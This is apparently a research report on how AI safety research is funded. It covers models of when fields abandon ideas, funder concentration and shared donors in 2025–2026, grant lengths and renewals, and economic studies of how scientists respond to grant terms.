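### How long to keep testing an unpopular idea

A field can abandon a good idea because of an unlucky early result. Suppose an established treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one works for 55%, but nobody knows the second figure. In a trial of 20 patients, the new treatment has a 25% chance of helping fewer than half. If every doctor hears the result immediately and goes back to the old treatment, no one will collect the data that would correct the mistake.

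The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem with a network of scientists who each use whichever option they currently think best and share the results with their neighbours. Networks with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better option, because some scientists kept testing it after others had given up. His real-world example was stomach ulcers. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) recounts how an influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers did not recover until the 1980s.

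Zollman's solution, transient diversity, is for scientists to pursue different ideas long enough to test them properly and then converge. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) found that either limited communication or stubborn scientists could keep an idea alive long enough, but the two together preserved disagreement for too long and gave worse results than either alone. A similar problem could arise in AI safety if a funder gives long, routinely renewed grants to teams that are already very reluctant to abandon their agendas.

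Restricting communication also helps only with certain problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) questioned the robustness of Zollman's results. According to Wu and O'Connor, it argues that almost any network finds the answer to an easy problem, so restricting communication only wastes time. For hard problems, the restriction keeps data from researchers when they most need it.

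Wu and O'Connor would rather have funders continue to support less popular ideas. They suggest giving most of the money to the leading approaches and a small, steady share to the others, which resembles a standard solution to the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Laboratories that work on the less promising ideas might need long grants to survive. Wu and O'Connor add that funders may owe these researchers some compensation because their work is less likely to lead to a celebrated discovery.

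A field with one main funder has an advantage here, because that funder can plan how all the money is divided among approaches. Several funders would have to coordinate, with some branching out when others concentrate on one approach. Suppose lie detection research received $200 million a year when the evidence turned against it. A dominant funder could move $180 million elsewhere and leave $20 million for the few teams with the best explanation of what had gone wrong. The field would redirect quickly and still have some protection if the finding was mistaken.

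This depends on the funder continuing to pay for work that it thinks will probably fail. Independent funders who disagree produce some of that variety without anyone planning it. When experts disagree about which approaches are promising, Wu and O'Connor suggest a lottery among the proposals that pass a basic test.

Some agendas may be worth supporting even after everyone agrees that they are inferior, because they lead to something better. *Better than Best* simulates groups searching for solutions to a complicated problem. Groups did worse when everyone always copied the best available solution than when members moved to any solution better than their own, which kept more possibilities open. An interpretability method that fails as a lie detector might still reveal something about how models represent facts, and a funder that judges agendas only by their current results would miss that.

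How much variety a funder should pay for depends partly on how much time there is. Wu and O'Connor recommend more exploration when accuracy matters most and less when a field needs a reasonably good answer quickly. AI safety arguably needs both accuracy and speed, since a false consensus about which methods work could be dangerous and AI capabilities are advancing rapidly.

### What happens to researchers who move

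Redirecting funding is of limited use if the researchers who change direction cannot stay in the field. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulation in which language models play the researchers, reviewers and grant panels. It followed more than 40,000 researchers across 61 simulated worlds. They choose topics, select real computer science papers to submit as their own, review one another's submissions and apply for grants. Each researcher has a budget and leaves the field when it runs out. A year of research costs 10 units, resubmitting a rejected paper costs 5, and a grant brings in 20.

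Jin and colleagues compared researchers who moved far from their earlier topics, those who moved to nearby topics, and those who mostly stayed on the same topics. Reviewers accepted 29.8% of papers from the first group, 37.2% from the second and 39.2% from the third. After ten years, 41.1% of those who moved far were still active, compared with about 53% of the others. All three groups started with the same amount of money, enough for about ten years of research without a grant, so the disadvantage took years to appear.

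The difficulty in changing topics was mostly getting published. Acceptance fell from 48.0% for the papers closest to a researcher's recent work to 21.8% for those furthest away, but the furthest papers that were accepted received about twice as many citations over three years as the closest ones. If real reviewers behave similarly, the lie-detector team could move to another area of interpretability with little harm to its publication record, but moving to an unrelated agenda would weaken that record just when the team needed a renewal. A funder that wants the team to move would have to allow for a weaker record for several years.

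Populations of mainly bold explorers covered more topics at first. Over ten years, though, they were less diverse than populations that mostly moved to nearby topics, because more of the explorers dropped out. Jin and colleagues conclude that policies to encourage exploration should also help exploratory researchers stay active.

In this simulation, early luck in winning a grant had no clear effect on later funding. Researchers who narrowly won a grant received 1.5 units less over the next three years than those who narrowly missed one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 units less to 11.5 units more, so the study could not exclude an advantage worth more than half a grant. In the largest simulated worlds, funding became much more unequal over the decade, but researchers remained spread across all 53 topics. In the simulation, money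 can therefore become concentrated among fewer people without becoming concentrated in fewer agendas.

Jin and colleagues included a setting that makes grant panels penalise applicants for moving away from their earlier work, but set it to zero in the runs they report. The explorers fell behind even without this penalty. The simulation does not vary the number of independent funders, and it never produces a finding that a topic is a dead end. It also relies on a single language model, which was instructed to give most papers low scores, so the percentages are not forecasts for real researchers.

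### Where the models agree and clash

Most of these models suggest that a funder who relies on recent results will get too little work on unfamiliar ideas. In Manso's model, a worker avoids new methods when early failure is penalized. Avin's reviewers overlook promising projects that are far from existing work, and in Jin and colleagues' model, researchers who explore new ideas run out of money. Small lenders in Dewatripont and Maskin's model make a related mistake by rejecting every slow project.

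The models lead to opposite conclusions about what a funder should promise. In Manso's model, the employer benefits from promising to keep the worker on after a failure, because the worker tries something uncertain and drops it if it fails. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender would benefit from promising to stop funding, because the borrower knows from the start that the project is weak and wants to finish it anyway.

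A funder could reduce the conflict by committing to the team instead of the project. It might guarantee the lie-detector researchers' salaries for three years but pay for work on the lie detector only while the evidence supports it. The researchers could then report bad news without losing their jobs, but they could not count on the funder to rescue a weak project. This would work less well for researchers whose skills are useful only for the old agenda.

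Avin's simulation also conflicts with the one by Jin and colleagues over whether turnover is good for a field. In Avin's, a scientist who leaves makes room for a newcomer who may have a completely different idea. In the largest worlds that Jin and colleagues simulated, the number of active researchers fell from 5,000 to about 2,530, and the field lost the bold explorers fastest. AI safety attracts many newcomers, so it is more like Avin's model. But if those newcomers learn the field from its existing research groups, they may mostly join the agendas that already have money, as Sakamoto's criticism suggests.

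Dewatripont and Maskin make the only direct comparison of concentrated and divided funding. In their model, dividing money among funders helps to stop projects that should never have started, while concentrating it helps projects that are slow but excellent. When a research agenda has produced few results after two years, a funder often cannot tell which kind of project it is.

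## What grant records show about who funds AI safety and for how long

Applying the delay formula or the published models to AI safety requires knowing how many funders there are, how independently they decide, and how long their grants last. Public records are fairly good on the number of funders but patchy on their independence and the length of their grants.

### How much the largest funder supplies

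Manifund, which runs an open platform for small grants, keeps a list of AI safety funders. The table shows Manifund's estimates as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, and each funder's share of the total.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
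| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
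| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Coefficient's giving more than doubles, but its share falls from 72% to 54% because the other funders' giving grows faster. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, more than triples its giving, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, starts from zero. The 72% is slightly too high because it leaves out Astralis, which made grants in 2025 but published no total for that year.

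The leading funder's share does not measure how the rest of the money is divided. For that, economists often use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares. It equals 1 when one funder supplies everything and 0.25 when four funders supply a quarter each. One divided by the index is the effective number of funders, which is how many funders giving equal amounts would produce the same index. For AI safety, the index falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026, so the effective number rises from 1.8 to 3.0.

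The index also affects how much outcomes vary in the earlier model, in which each funder takes a random time to accept a finding. If every funder has the same chance p of having moved its money, the expected share moved is p however the money is divided, but its variance is p(1 − p) times the index. When p is 63%, the standard deviation is 48 percentage points with one funder, 35 with the 2025 shares, 28 with the 2026 shares and 24 with four equal funders. By this measure, the field is now closer to having four funders than one, but at most 46% of the 2026 money can move until Coefficient accepts the finding.

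Manifund warns that many of the inputs are guesses. Coefficient's $1 billion is its planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If $700 million of that went to AI safety, Coefficient's share would fall from 54% to 45%, and the effective number of funders would be 3.9. Some of the other figures are also too broad. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, including animal welfare, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological defences and AI's effects on young people. For technical safety research alone, Coefficient's share could be higher or lower than 54%.

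The estimates also change quickly. In July, Manifund doubled the growth in Longview's reported total over the first half of the year to estimate about $350 million for 2026. By November it had switched to Longview's own target of $200 million, from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The higher figure would put Coefficient's share at 50%. Double counting affects that share less. Coefficient funds BlueDot, for example, which makes its own grants, but removing both BlueDot and Manifund from the table would raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

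The largest uncertainty is the OpenAI Foundation. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient would supply 62% of the 2026 money and the effective number of funders would be 2.4. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund observed in July that the other big funders had all been in the field for years. Public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

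### Shared donors and shared advisers

The effective number of funders is calculated as if each row of the table were a separate decision-maker, but several rows overlap. If all of Coefficient's money is attributed to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also counting Moskovitz's gifts to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons raises the largest funder's share only from 54% to 56%, because Coefficient is already so large.

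The overlap matters more to an applicant whom Coefficient has turned down. Someone who then applies to both smaller funds is still asking partly for Moskovitz's money, although different people will judge the proposal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other main donor to both funds. He offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders supplied another $10 million.

Funders with separate money may still rely on the same people for advice. Open Philanthropy told applicants to its governance call that Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists might fund a strong proposal. This widens the pool of money, but the same staff read the applications. Smaller funders have ties too. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The former head of that programme moved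 to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund consults a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed grants, though the panel has no power to decide them. The four members it has named include FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both do AI safety research and have received money from Coefficient.

A public funding programme can also have many backers. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research, has backers including Schmidt Sciences, Zhang's fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A researcher who wins a grant from it is supported by many funders but may have convinced only one set of reviewers.

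A single row can also cover several independent donors or evaluators. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators, but these two funds account for only 6% of the expected money. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams who could disagree with one another, but they work for one organisation with one set of priorities.

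Having several funders can protect a grantee if one of them withdraws. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others as FAR.AI's principal supporters in 2025. One of the other two, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, now appears to be winding down. FAR.AI can probably survive that, but having several funders would also help it continue an agenda that one of them had given up on.

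### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Funders who never speak to each other can still gain and lose money at the same time if they hold shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Among older funders, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. Some may have sold or given away their shares since.

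Some funders have tried to limit this exposure. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. They want their funding of AI policy to be free of any financial interest in the companies the policy would affect. The rule covers investments they make as part of their grantmaking, but it does not make Good Ventures' budget independent of the stock market.

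A fall in AI share prices could therefore shrink several budgets in the table at once. As in the earlier calculation, new agendas would lose the most, regardless of the evidence for them. A rise in share prices would have the opposite effect. This has some advantage, because donors would have more money when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when safety research is most urgent. But they may have to sell shares before they can give more, and the price can fall first.

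Coefficient's Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW noted that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic listed in November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways charitable money could come from the listing.

The first source is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. The second source is employees, about half of whom take part in a donation programme in which the company adds one or three shares for every share they pledge. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged $23 billion, which would bring in about $53 billion more from the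 company. The third source is the seven co-founders, who have said they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

Very little of this can reach researchers soon. Anthropic has published no timetable for the fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

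The Public Benefit Fund may also pay for little outside safety research. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its own safety and interpretability work will stay inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggested that the fund make large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of a problem to address. Anthropic's employees and founders are perhaps more likely to fund AI safety, since some of them have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. But Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that their priorities remain uncertain and that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for a share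 of the money.

If the Public Benefit Fund gave even 1% of its value to AI safety each year, it would contribute $740 million. Added to the other 2026 figures in the table, this would reduce Coefficient's share to 39% and raise the effective number of funders to 4.0. However, the fund and the OpenAI Foundation would together supply 38% of the field's money, and that portion would depend directly on the share prices of two AI companies. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares at $156 billion on the day of the listing, when the shares traded at about $95. By the close of trading the following Monday, the same shares were worth $144 billion, a drop of twelve times what Coefficient expects to spend in 2026.

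### How long the grants last

The length of a grant is much harder to find than its amount. A list of 25 AI grants that Open Philanthropy published around early 2025 has columns for the title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but none for length. Readers have to look for the length in each grant's description, which often omits it. The table below counts the lengths stated in 17 descriptions of AI grants from Open Philanthropy's archive. The sample is small and not random.

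| Stated term | Grants | Total amount |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | $1.9 million |
| Two years | 6 | $6.5 million |
| Three years or more | 0 | – |
| None stated | 10 | $15.4 million |

The two-year grants include Open Philanthropy's $2 million to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and its $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The only one-year grant is the exit grant to the Center for AI Safety.

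Grants with no recorded term are of several kinds. Open Philanthropy gave $20,000 for hackathon prizes, which need no term, and $660,000 for research by one winter's participants in MATS, a training programme. But most of the money without a term is in two gifts worth $11 million to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose president could spend them as he chose. He could presumably redirect that money quickly, so the length of the grant hardly matters.

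Some grants run longer, and many of these are at universities. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received two consecutive five-year grants, of about $5.6 million in 2016 and $11.4 million in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records $1.5 million over three years for Percy Liang's group, which Open Philanthropy hoped would help train younger researchers. Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas has three years of funding to apply complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require) to AI safety. Universities often prefer long grants because doctoral students need several years of support.

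Some university grants are short, such as the $885,000 over two years that Good Ventures records for another AI safety group at Texas. Larger grants do not necessarily last longer. According to Good Ventures, a language model alignment project led by Samuel Bowman at New York University got $40,000 over three years, while Redwood Research's far larger grant lasts two. The three-year grants to Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact show that long grants no longer go mainly to academics.

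Open calls usually offer shorter grants. The preferred length in the governance call described earlier was one or two years. Open Philanthropy expected individual research projects under its 2025 technical call to last 6 to 24 months, according to the text reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences ran a call with Google DeepMind and others on the safety of systems with many AI agents, offering awards of one to two years. BlueDot's grants for starting new projects last 6 to 12 months. AI Forge, an American government programme for university research, offers about $1.5 million for a single year, so public grants aren't necessarily longer than philanthropic ones.

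If AI safety grants typically last two years, the earlier formula gives an average of one year for promised money to leave a discredited agenda if no grants are renewed, or about 1.2 years after allowing for the rapid growth in Coefficient's commitments. If half of the grants were renewed on the same terms despite the finding, the average would rise from one year to three. On these figures, grant length is a modest obstacle to redirecting research, and whether grants are renewed matters much more.

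The 2025 list also gives a rough idea of how much money grantees can redirect themselves. Of the 25 grants, 24 have a stated amount, and they total $27.9 million. Three of these, with 31% of the money, are for general support. Two more are at least partly for operating costs, which brings the share to 39%. That is close to the 40% used as an example earlier, though a few large grants could easily change it.

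### What happens when a grant ends

Some of Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions mention earlier grants to the same recipient. In the part of the sample where they do, four of the seven AI grants followed previous support. They went to RAND, the Center for AI Safety, the London Initiative for Safe AI and ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment research. The gaps between grants vary widely. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* shows that ARENA received a grant in January 2025, six months after its previous one. Liang's group received grants four years apart, in 2017 and 2021.

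The two grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI cover about a decade, with one renewal decision between them. A programme funded six months at a time would need about twenty decisions over the same period, though its funder might approve each with little thought.

Following these chains by recipient can miss part of the money. Good Ventures records a two-year, $500,000 grant for interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the recipient was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university groups with their operations. The same nonprofit received the money for Bowman's project in New York. In the 2025 list, the Berkeley laboratory InterACT has one grant through the university and a smaller one through this nonprofit.

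A renewal may also come from a different funder. Timaeus, which studies how training data and model design affect what a model learns, began with $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors in August 2023, according to the fundraising post *Regranting in 2026*. Open Philanthropy later gave it almost $1.6 million for operating expenses. It has since merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Any one funder's records would leave out the beginning or the end of this history, and someone measuring only the first funder's renewals could mistake a successful project for one that had lost its support.

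These chains of grants can't be used to calculate a renewal rate, because the database doesn't record failed applications for a second grant or decisions not to apply. The exit grant to the Center for AI Safety is unusual because the funder labelled it as the end of its support. Even a renewal rate calculated from complete records would not be the r in the earlier formula, because r covers only discredited agendas.

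### Missing grants, uncertain dates and vague topics

Grant databases sometimes omit the largest grants. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database listed 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026 in its two main AI-related funds. The database did not include the grants to Resolution and Redwood, or $10 million for a new institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Those three total more than $240 million, so anyone who measured Coefficient's 2026 priorities from its database in November would have missed almost half of the known money.

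Other funders disclose less. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that this lets Longview use those funds for confidential or riskier projects. Manifund has tried to fill such gaps with Trace, a database that combines the published records of many funders. *Announcing Trace* reported that it covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants, and by November the total had grown to $3.5 billion. Some of this total is estimated. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists $47 million, but individual grants account for only 9% of it.

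Dates create a different problem, because a funder may announce, approve and pay a grant at different times. According to Inside Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026 but had paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements rather than payments. Coefficient's records also change after publication. Its 2025 total for one fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, probably because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. A researcher measuring a delay of a few months in redirecting research could easily mistake such a correction for a change of priorities.

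The research agenda is the hardest thing to recover from grant records. Manifund cautions that AI assigns most of Trace's cause labels and that they may be wrong. Even a correct label such as "AI safety" would not distinguish interpretability from AI control. Grant titles sometimes help, as with the University of Illinois's project on cryptographic proofs for AI audits. But a title like "AI Safety Research" could cover almost any agenda in the field, and a general support grant may pay for several at once. The grant might look the same before and after a bad result in lie detection, so someone would have to follow what the grantees published and whom they hired to find out whether money had left that work.

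## Studies of how scientists respond to longer, larger and interrupted grants

Grant records show where money went, but not whether a researcher with a longer grant would have left a failing agenda sooner. Economists have studied how scientists respond to the terms of their funding, mostly in American universities and especially in medicine. They have measured willingness to take risks, choice of topic and whether people keep their jobs. None of the studies below examined how scientists react to a decisive finding, so they are only indirect evidence about redirection.

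### Secure funding and changes of subject

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation, funds biomedical scientists. It chooses people rather than proposals, lets them change what they work on, and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers.

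The HHMI appointees and the prizewinners differed before HHMI appointed anyone. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the appointees, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date. The weighting adjusts for differences that appear in the records, such as earlier papers and funding. Comparing changes removes fixed differences, such as one scientist always publishing more than another. Neither step corrects the comparison if HHMI's judges noticed something in an interview that would have raised a scientist's later output anyway.

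After these adjustments, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign of bolder choices, but scientists who publish 39% more papers would probably have about 39% more flops even if their choices were no bolder.

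The subjects of the papers are more relevant to redirection. Azoulay and colleagues used the keywords attached to each paper to measure how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. HHMI investigators used newer keywords than the comparison group, and a standardised measure of overlap between their keywords before and after the appointment was about 18% lower. Journals from a wider range of fields also cited their work. These scientists changed direction, although we can't tell from the keywords whether they were leaving dead ends or abandoning work that was going well.

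HHMI's results may owe less to the length of its grants than to renewal, which differed much more between HHMI and the NIH. According to a critique on the blog Nintil, a standard NIH grant lasts about five years and a current HHMI appointment lasts seven. Azoulay and colleagues described three years as typical for the NIH, using data that went back to 1960, but Nintil found that fewer than 10% of standard grants are that short. HHMI renewed over 80% of its investigators and gave the others two years of money to wind down, so the median investigator kept HHMI support for 16 years. An NIH project had roughly a 30% chance of a first renewal.

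By the earlier formula, such a high renewal rate would keep money in a discredited agenda for decades. HHMI avoided this at least partly because it renewed people and let them choose what to work on. Its investigators also believed that reviewers were lenient about results at the first review and looked mainly for new projects with uncertain payoffs, so they had a reason to change direction.

Nintil's main objection is that HHMI picked better scientists. Before their appointments, its investigators had already published an average of 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group, and by the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. That increase is much smaller than 96%, though career totals would understate a real effect if they include papers from before the appointment. The most successful HHMI investigator had 144 such papers, compared with 38 for the most successful scientist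 in the much larger comparison group, which suggests a difference in ability that no weighting could fully correct.

HHMI investigators also had more money than the comparison group. Nintil puts HHMI's support at around $1 million a year, while *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) puts the average standard NIH grant at $1.7 million over three to five years. The HHMI study cannot separate the effect of this money from the effects of greater freedom and security. It is therefore reasonable evidence that the whole package encourages able scientists to change subject, but weak evidence that an extra year on an ordinary project grant would do the same.

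### Changing the length alone

HHMI lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risks. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea by varying a grant's length separately from its size. They surveyed professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities and asked each one to imagine receiving a grant for any research they liked. Each grant had a randomly chosen total, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a randomly chosen length, from two to ten years. The 4,175 professors in the sample then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

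The table shows how many professors chose each change and the effects, in percentage points, that Myers and Tham's estimates imply for a grant twice as long, twice as large, or both.

| Change | Chose it | Twice the length, same total | Twice the total, same length | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
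| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 | −5.6 |
| Pursue work less related to current projects | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but had almost no effect on whether they would move to new work. The 95% confidence interval for doubling the length runs from 1.5 points less interest in new work to 2.6 points more. The longer grants in the survey spread the same money over more years, whereas AI safety funders who offer a longer grant usually add years at the same annual rate. The last column shows that case, and the estimated effect on new work is slightly negative.

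Longer grants increased interest in riskier projects among professors with tenure, who have permanent jobs. Myers and Tham found that doubling a grant's length raised this interest by about 7 percentage points more for them than for untenured professors, who showed no increase. They suggest that a longer grant is of little use to someone whose university will still decide within a few years whether to keep them. Longer grants seem to encourage riskier research more when scientists also have job security, so a funder that offers only longer grants may see little effect.

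Larger grants led professors to expand what they were already doing. Myers and Tham suggest this may be because new projects need scarce resources, such as a suitable new researcher, which makes it hard to spend more than a small amount on exploring an idea. The shift towards ongoing projects remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing ten effects at once, but the shift away from new work did not. If AI safety teams behave similarly, a funder that doubles a successful team's budget should expect more of the same research.

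All these effects are small for the changes funders actually make. Myers and Tham estimate that making a grant 15–30% longer or larger would change the probability of choosing any given strategy by only 1–2 percentage points. In 2015 one NIH institute introduced awards that were about 30% longer and 15% smaller than its standard grants, partly so that researchers could pursue new directions. The survey implies that this would change those probabilities by about one percentage point.

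Myers and Tham also asked what an extra year was worth. They showed each professor a shorter grant with a stated amount and a longer grant with the amount missing, and asked what amount would make the two equally attractive. On average, professors valued $782,000 over 3.5 years the same as $607,000 over eight years. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as A^0.77 × D^0.23, where A is the total amount and D is the length. Under this formula, a professor with $782,000 would give up about $57,000, or 7%, to extend the grant from 3.5 years to 4.5. Excluding the professors most willing to trade money for time lowers the figure to between $34,000 and $54,000, so about $50,000 is a fair summary.

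These professors would presumably have offered more if short grants were preventing them from doing the research they wanted. The result weakens the claim that grant length by itself changes what researchers work on, and makes the HHMI finding look more like an effect of freedom, renewal or selection. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably affect who applies more than what researchers do afterwards. That could be important in AI safety, where a three-year offer may persuade someone to leave a secure job when a one-year offer would not.

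The answers are limited evidence because the question was hypothetical and the professors lost no money by answering carelessly. Only 3.3% of the professors whom Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although those who did had similar funding and publication records to those who didn't. They were asked to imagine an unexpected grant in addition to their existing support, which averaged about $430,000 in guaranteed research money over five years. For most of them, the grant would not decide whether they could continue in research. They were also planning at the start of a grant. Someone who says a long grant would not lead them to new work might still use its third year to leave a failed project, and the survey did not cover that possibility. It also left out one-year grants, which some AI safety funders favour.

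### What a gap between grants does to a laboratory

Shorter grants need renewing more often, and each time the new money can arrive late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, by Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues, measures what happens to laboratory staff when it is late. Among laboratories that won renewal of standard NIH grants, they compared those whose new money arrived on time with those that waited more than 30 days. Over 20% of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 involved such a wait. They used university payroll data to identify the people each grant supported, and tax records to see where those people worked before and after.

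In laboratories with only one of these grants, a gap raised the chance that a worker would have no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country, and their chance of publishing in a given year fell by 90%. Those who stayed and kept working earned 20% less than colleagues whose laboratories had no gap.

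Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, apparently because universities and laboratory heads could not cover even a month or two of missing funding. One scientist told Tham and colleagues that a technician had started looking for work because the funding was uncertain, and had taken another job by the time the money came through. Renewals are still running late. *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, counted over 400 NIH projects that were more than 60 days past their expected renewal.

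Differences in quality between the two groups of laboratories are unlikely to explain the results. Every grant in the study was eventually renewed, the groups were similar beforehand, and the results held after Tham and colleagues accounted for how many times each laboratory had needed to reapply. The interruptions therefore harmed projects that the funder wanted to continue. Because every grant was renewed, the study does not measure what happens when a funder ends a project for good. It also does not measure whether the people who left would have done valuable work.

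If every renewal carried a 20% chance of a gap in funding, a laboratory on five-year grants would renew once in ten years and have a 20% chance of at least one gap. A laboratory on two-year grants would renew four times and have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴), and one on one-year grants would renew nine times and have an 87% chance. Coefficient can decide much faster than the NIH, where successful applicants typically wait 8 to 20 months for money, so its rate of gaps may be far lower. Still, a funder that shortens its grants to redirect money faster may lose some of the people it would have redirected.

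Interruptions showed no effect on the employment of faculty members or of anyone in laboratories with more than one of these grants. The extra grants protected these laboratories even though they also came from the NIH, so the protection did not require a second funder. A dominant funder could offer similar protection by giving a team two grants that end at different times, or by deciding on renewals early, though early decisions also slow redirection.

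### The price of drawing scientists to a new topic

A funder with uncommitted money and a better agenda still needs researchers to work on it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to attract them. Myers used data on NIH calls for proposals on topics the agency had chosen to examine which scientists responded and how far the topic was from their own work.

Myers found that getting a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic required a substantial increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier draft appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). It reports that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a qualitatively small change. The published abstract does not repeat these figures, so they are better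 treated as rough estimates.

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A funder could quadruple it by making grants four times as large, or by keeping their size the same and raising an applicant's chance of winning from 10% to 40%. The second method costs less per grant, but it requires the funder to support a large share of applicants.

Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which might more than offset the extra cost of those grants. In the draft, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

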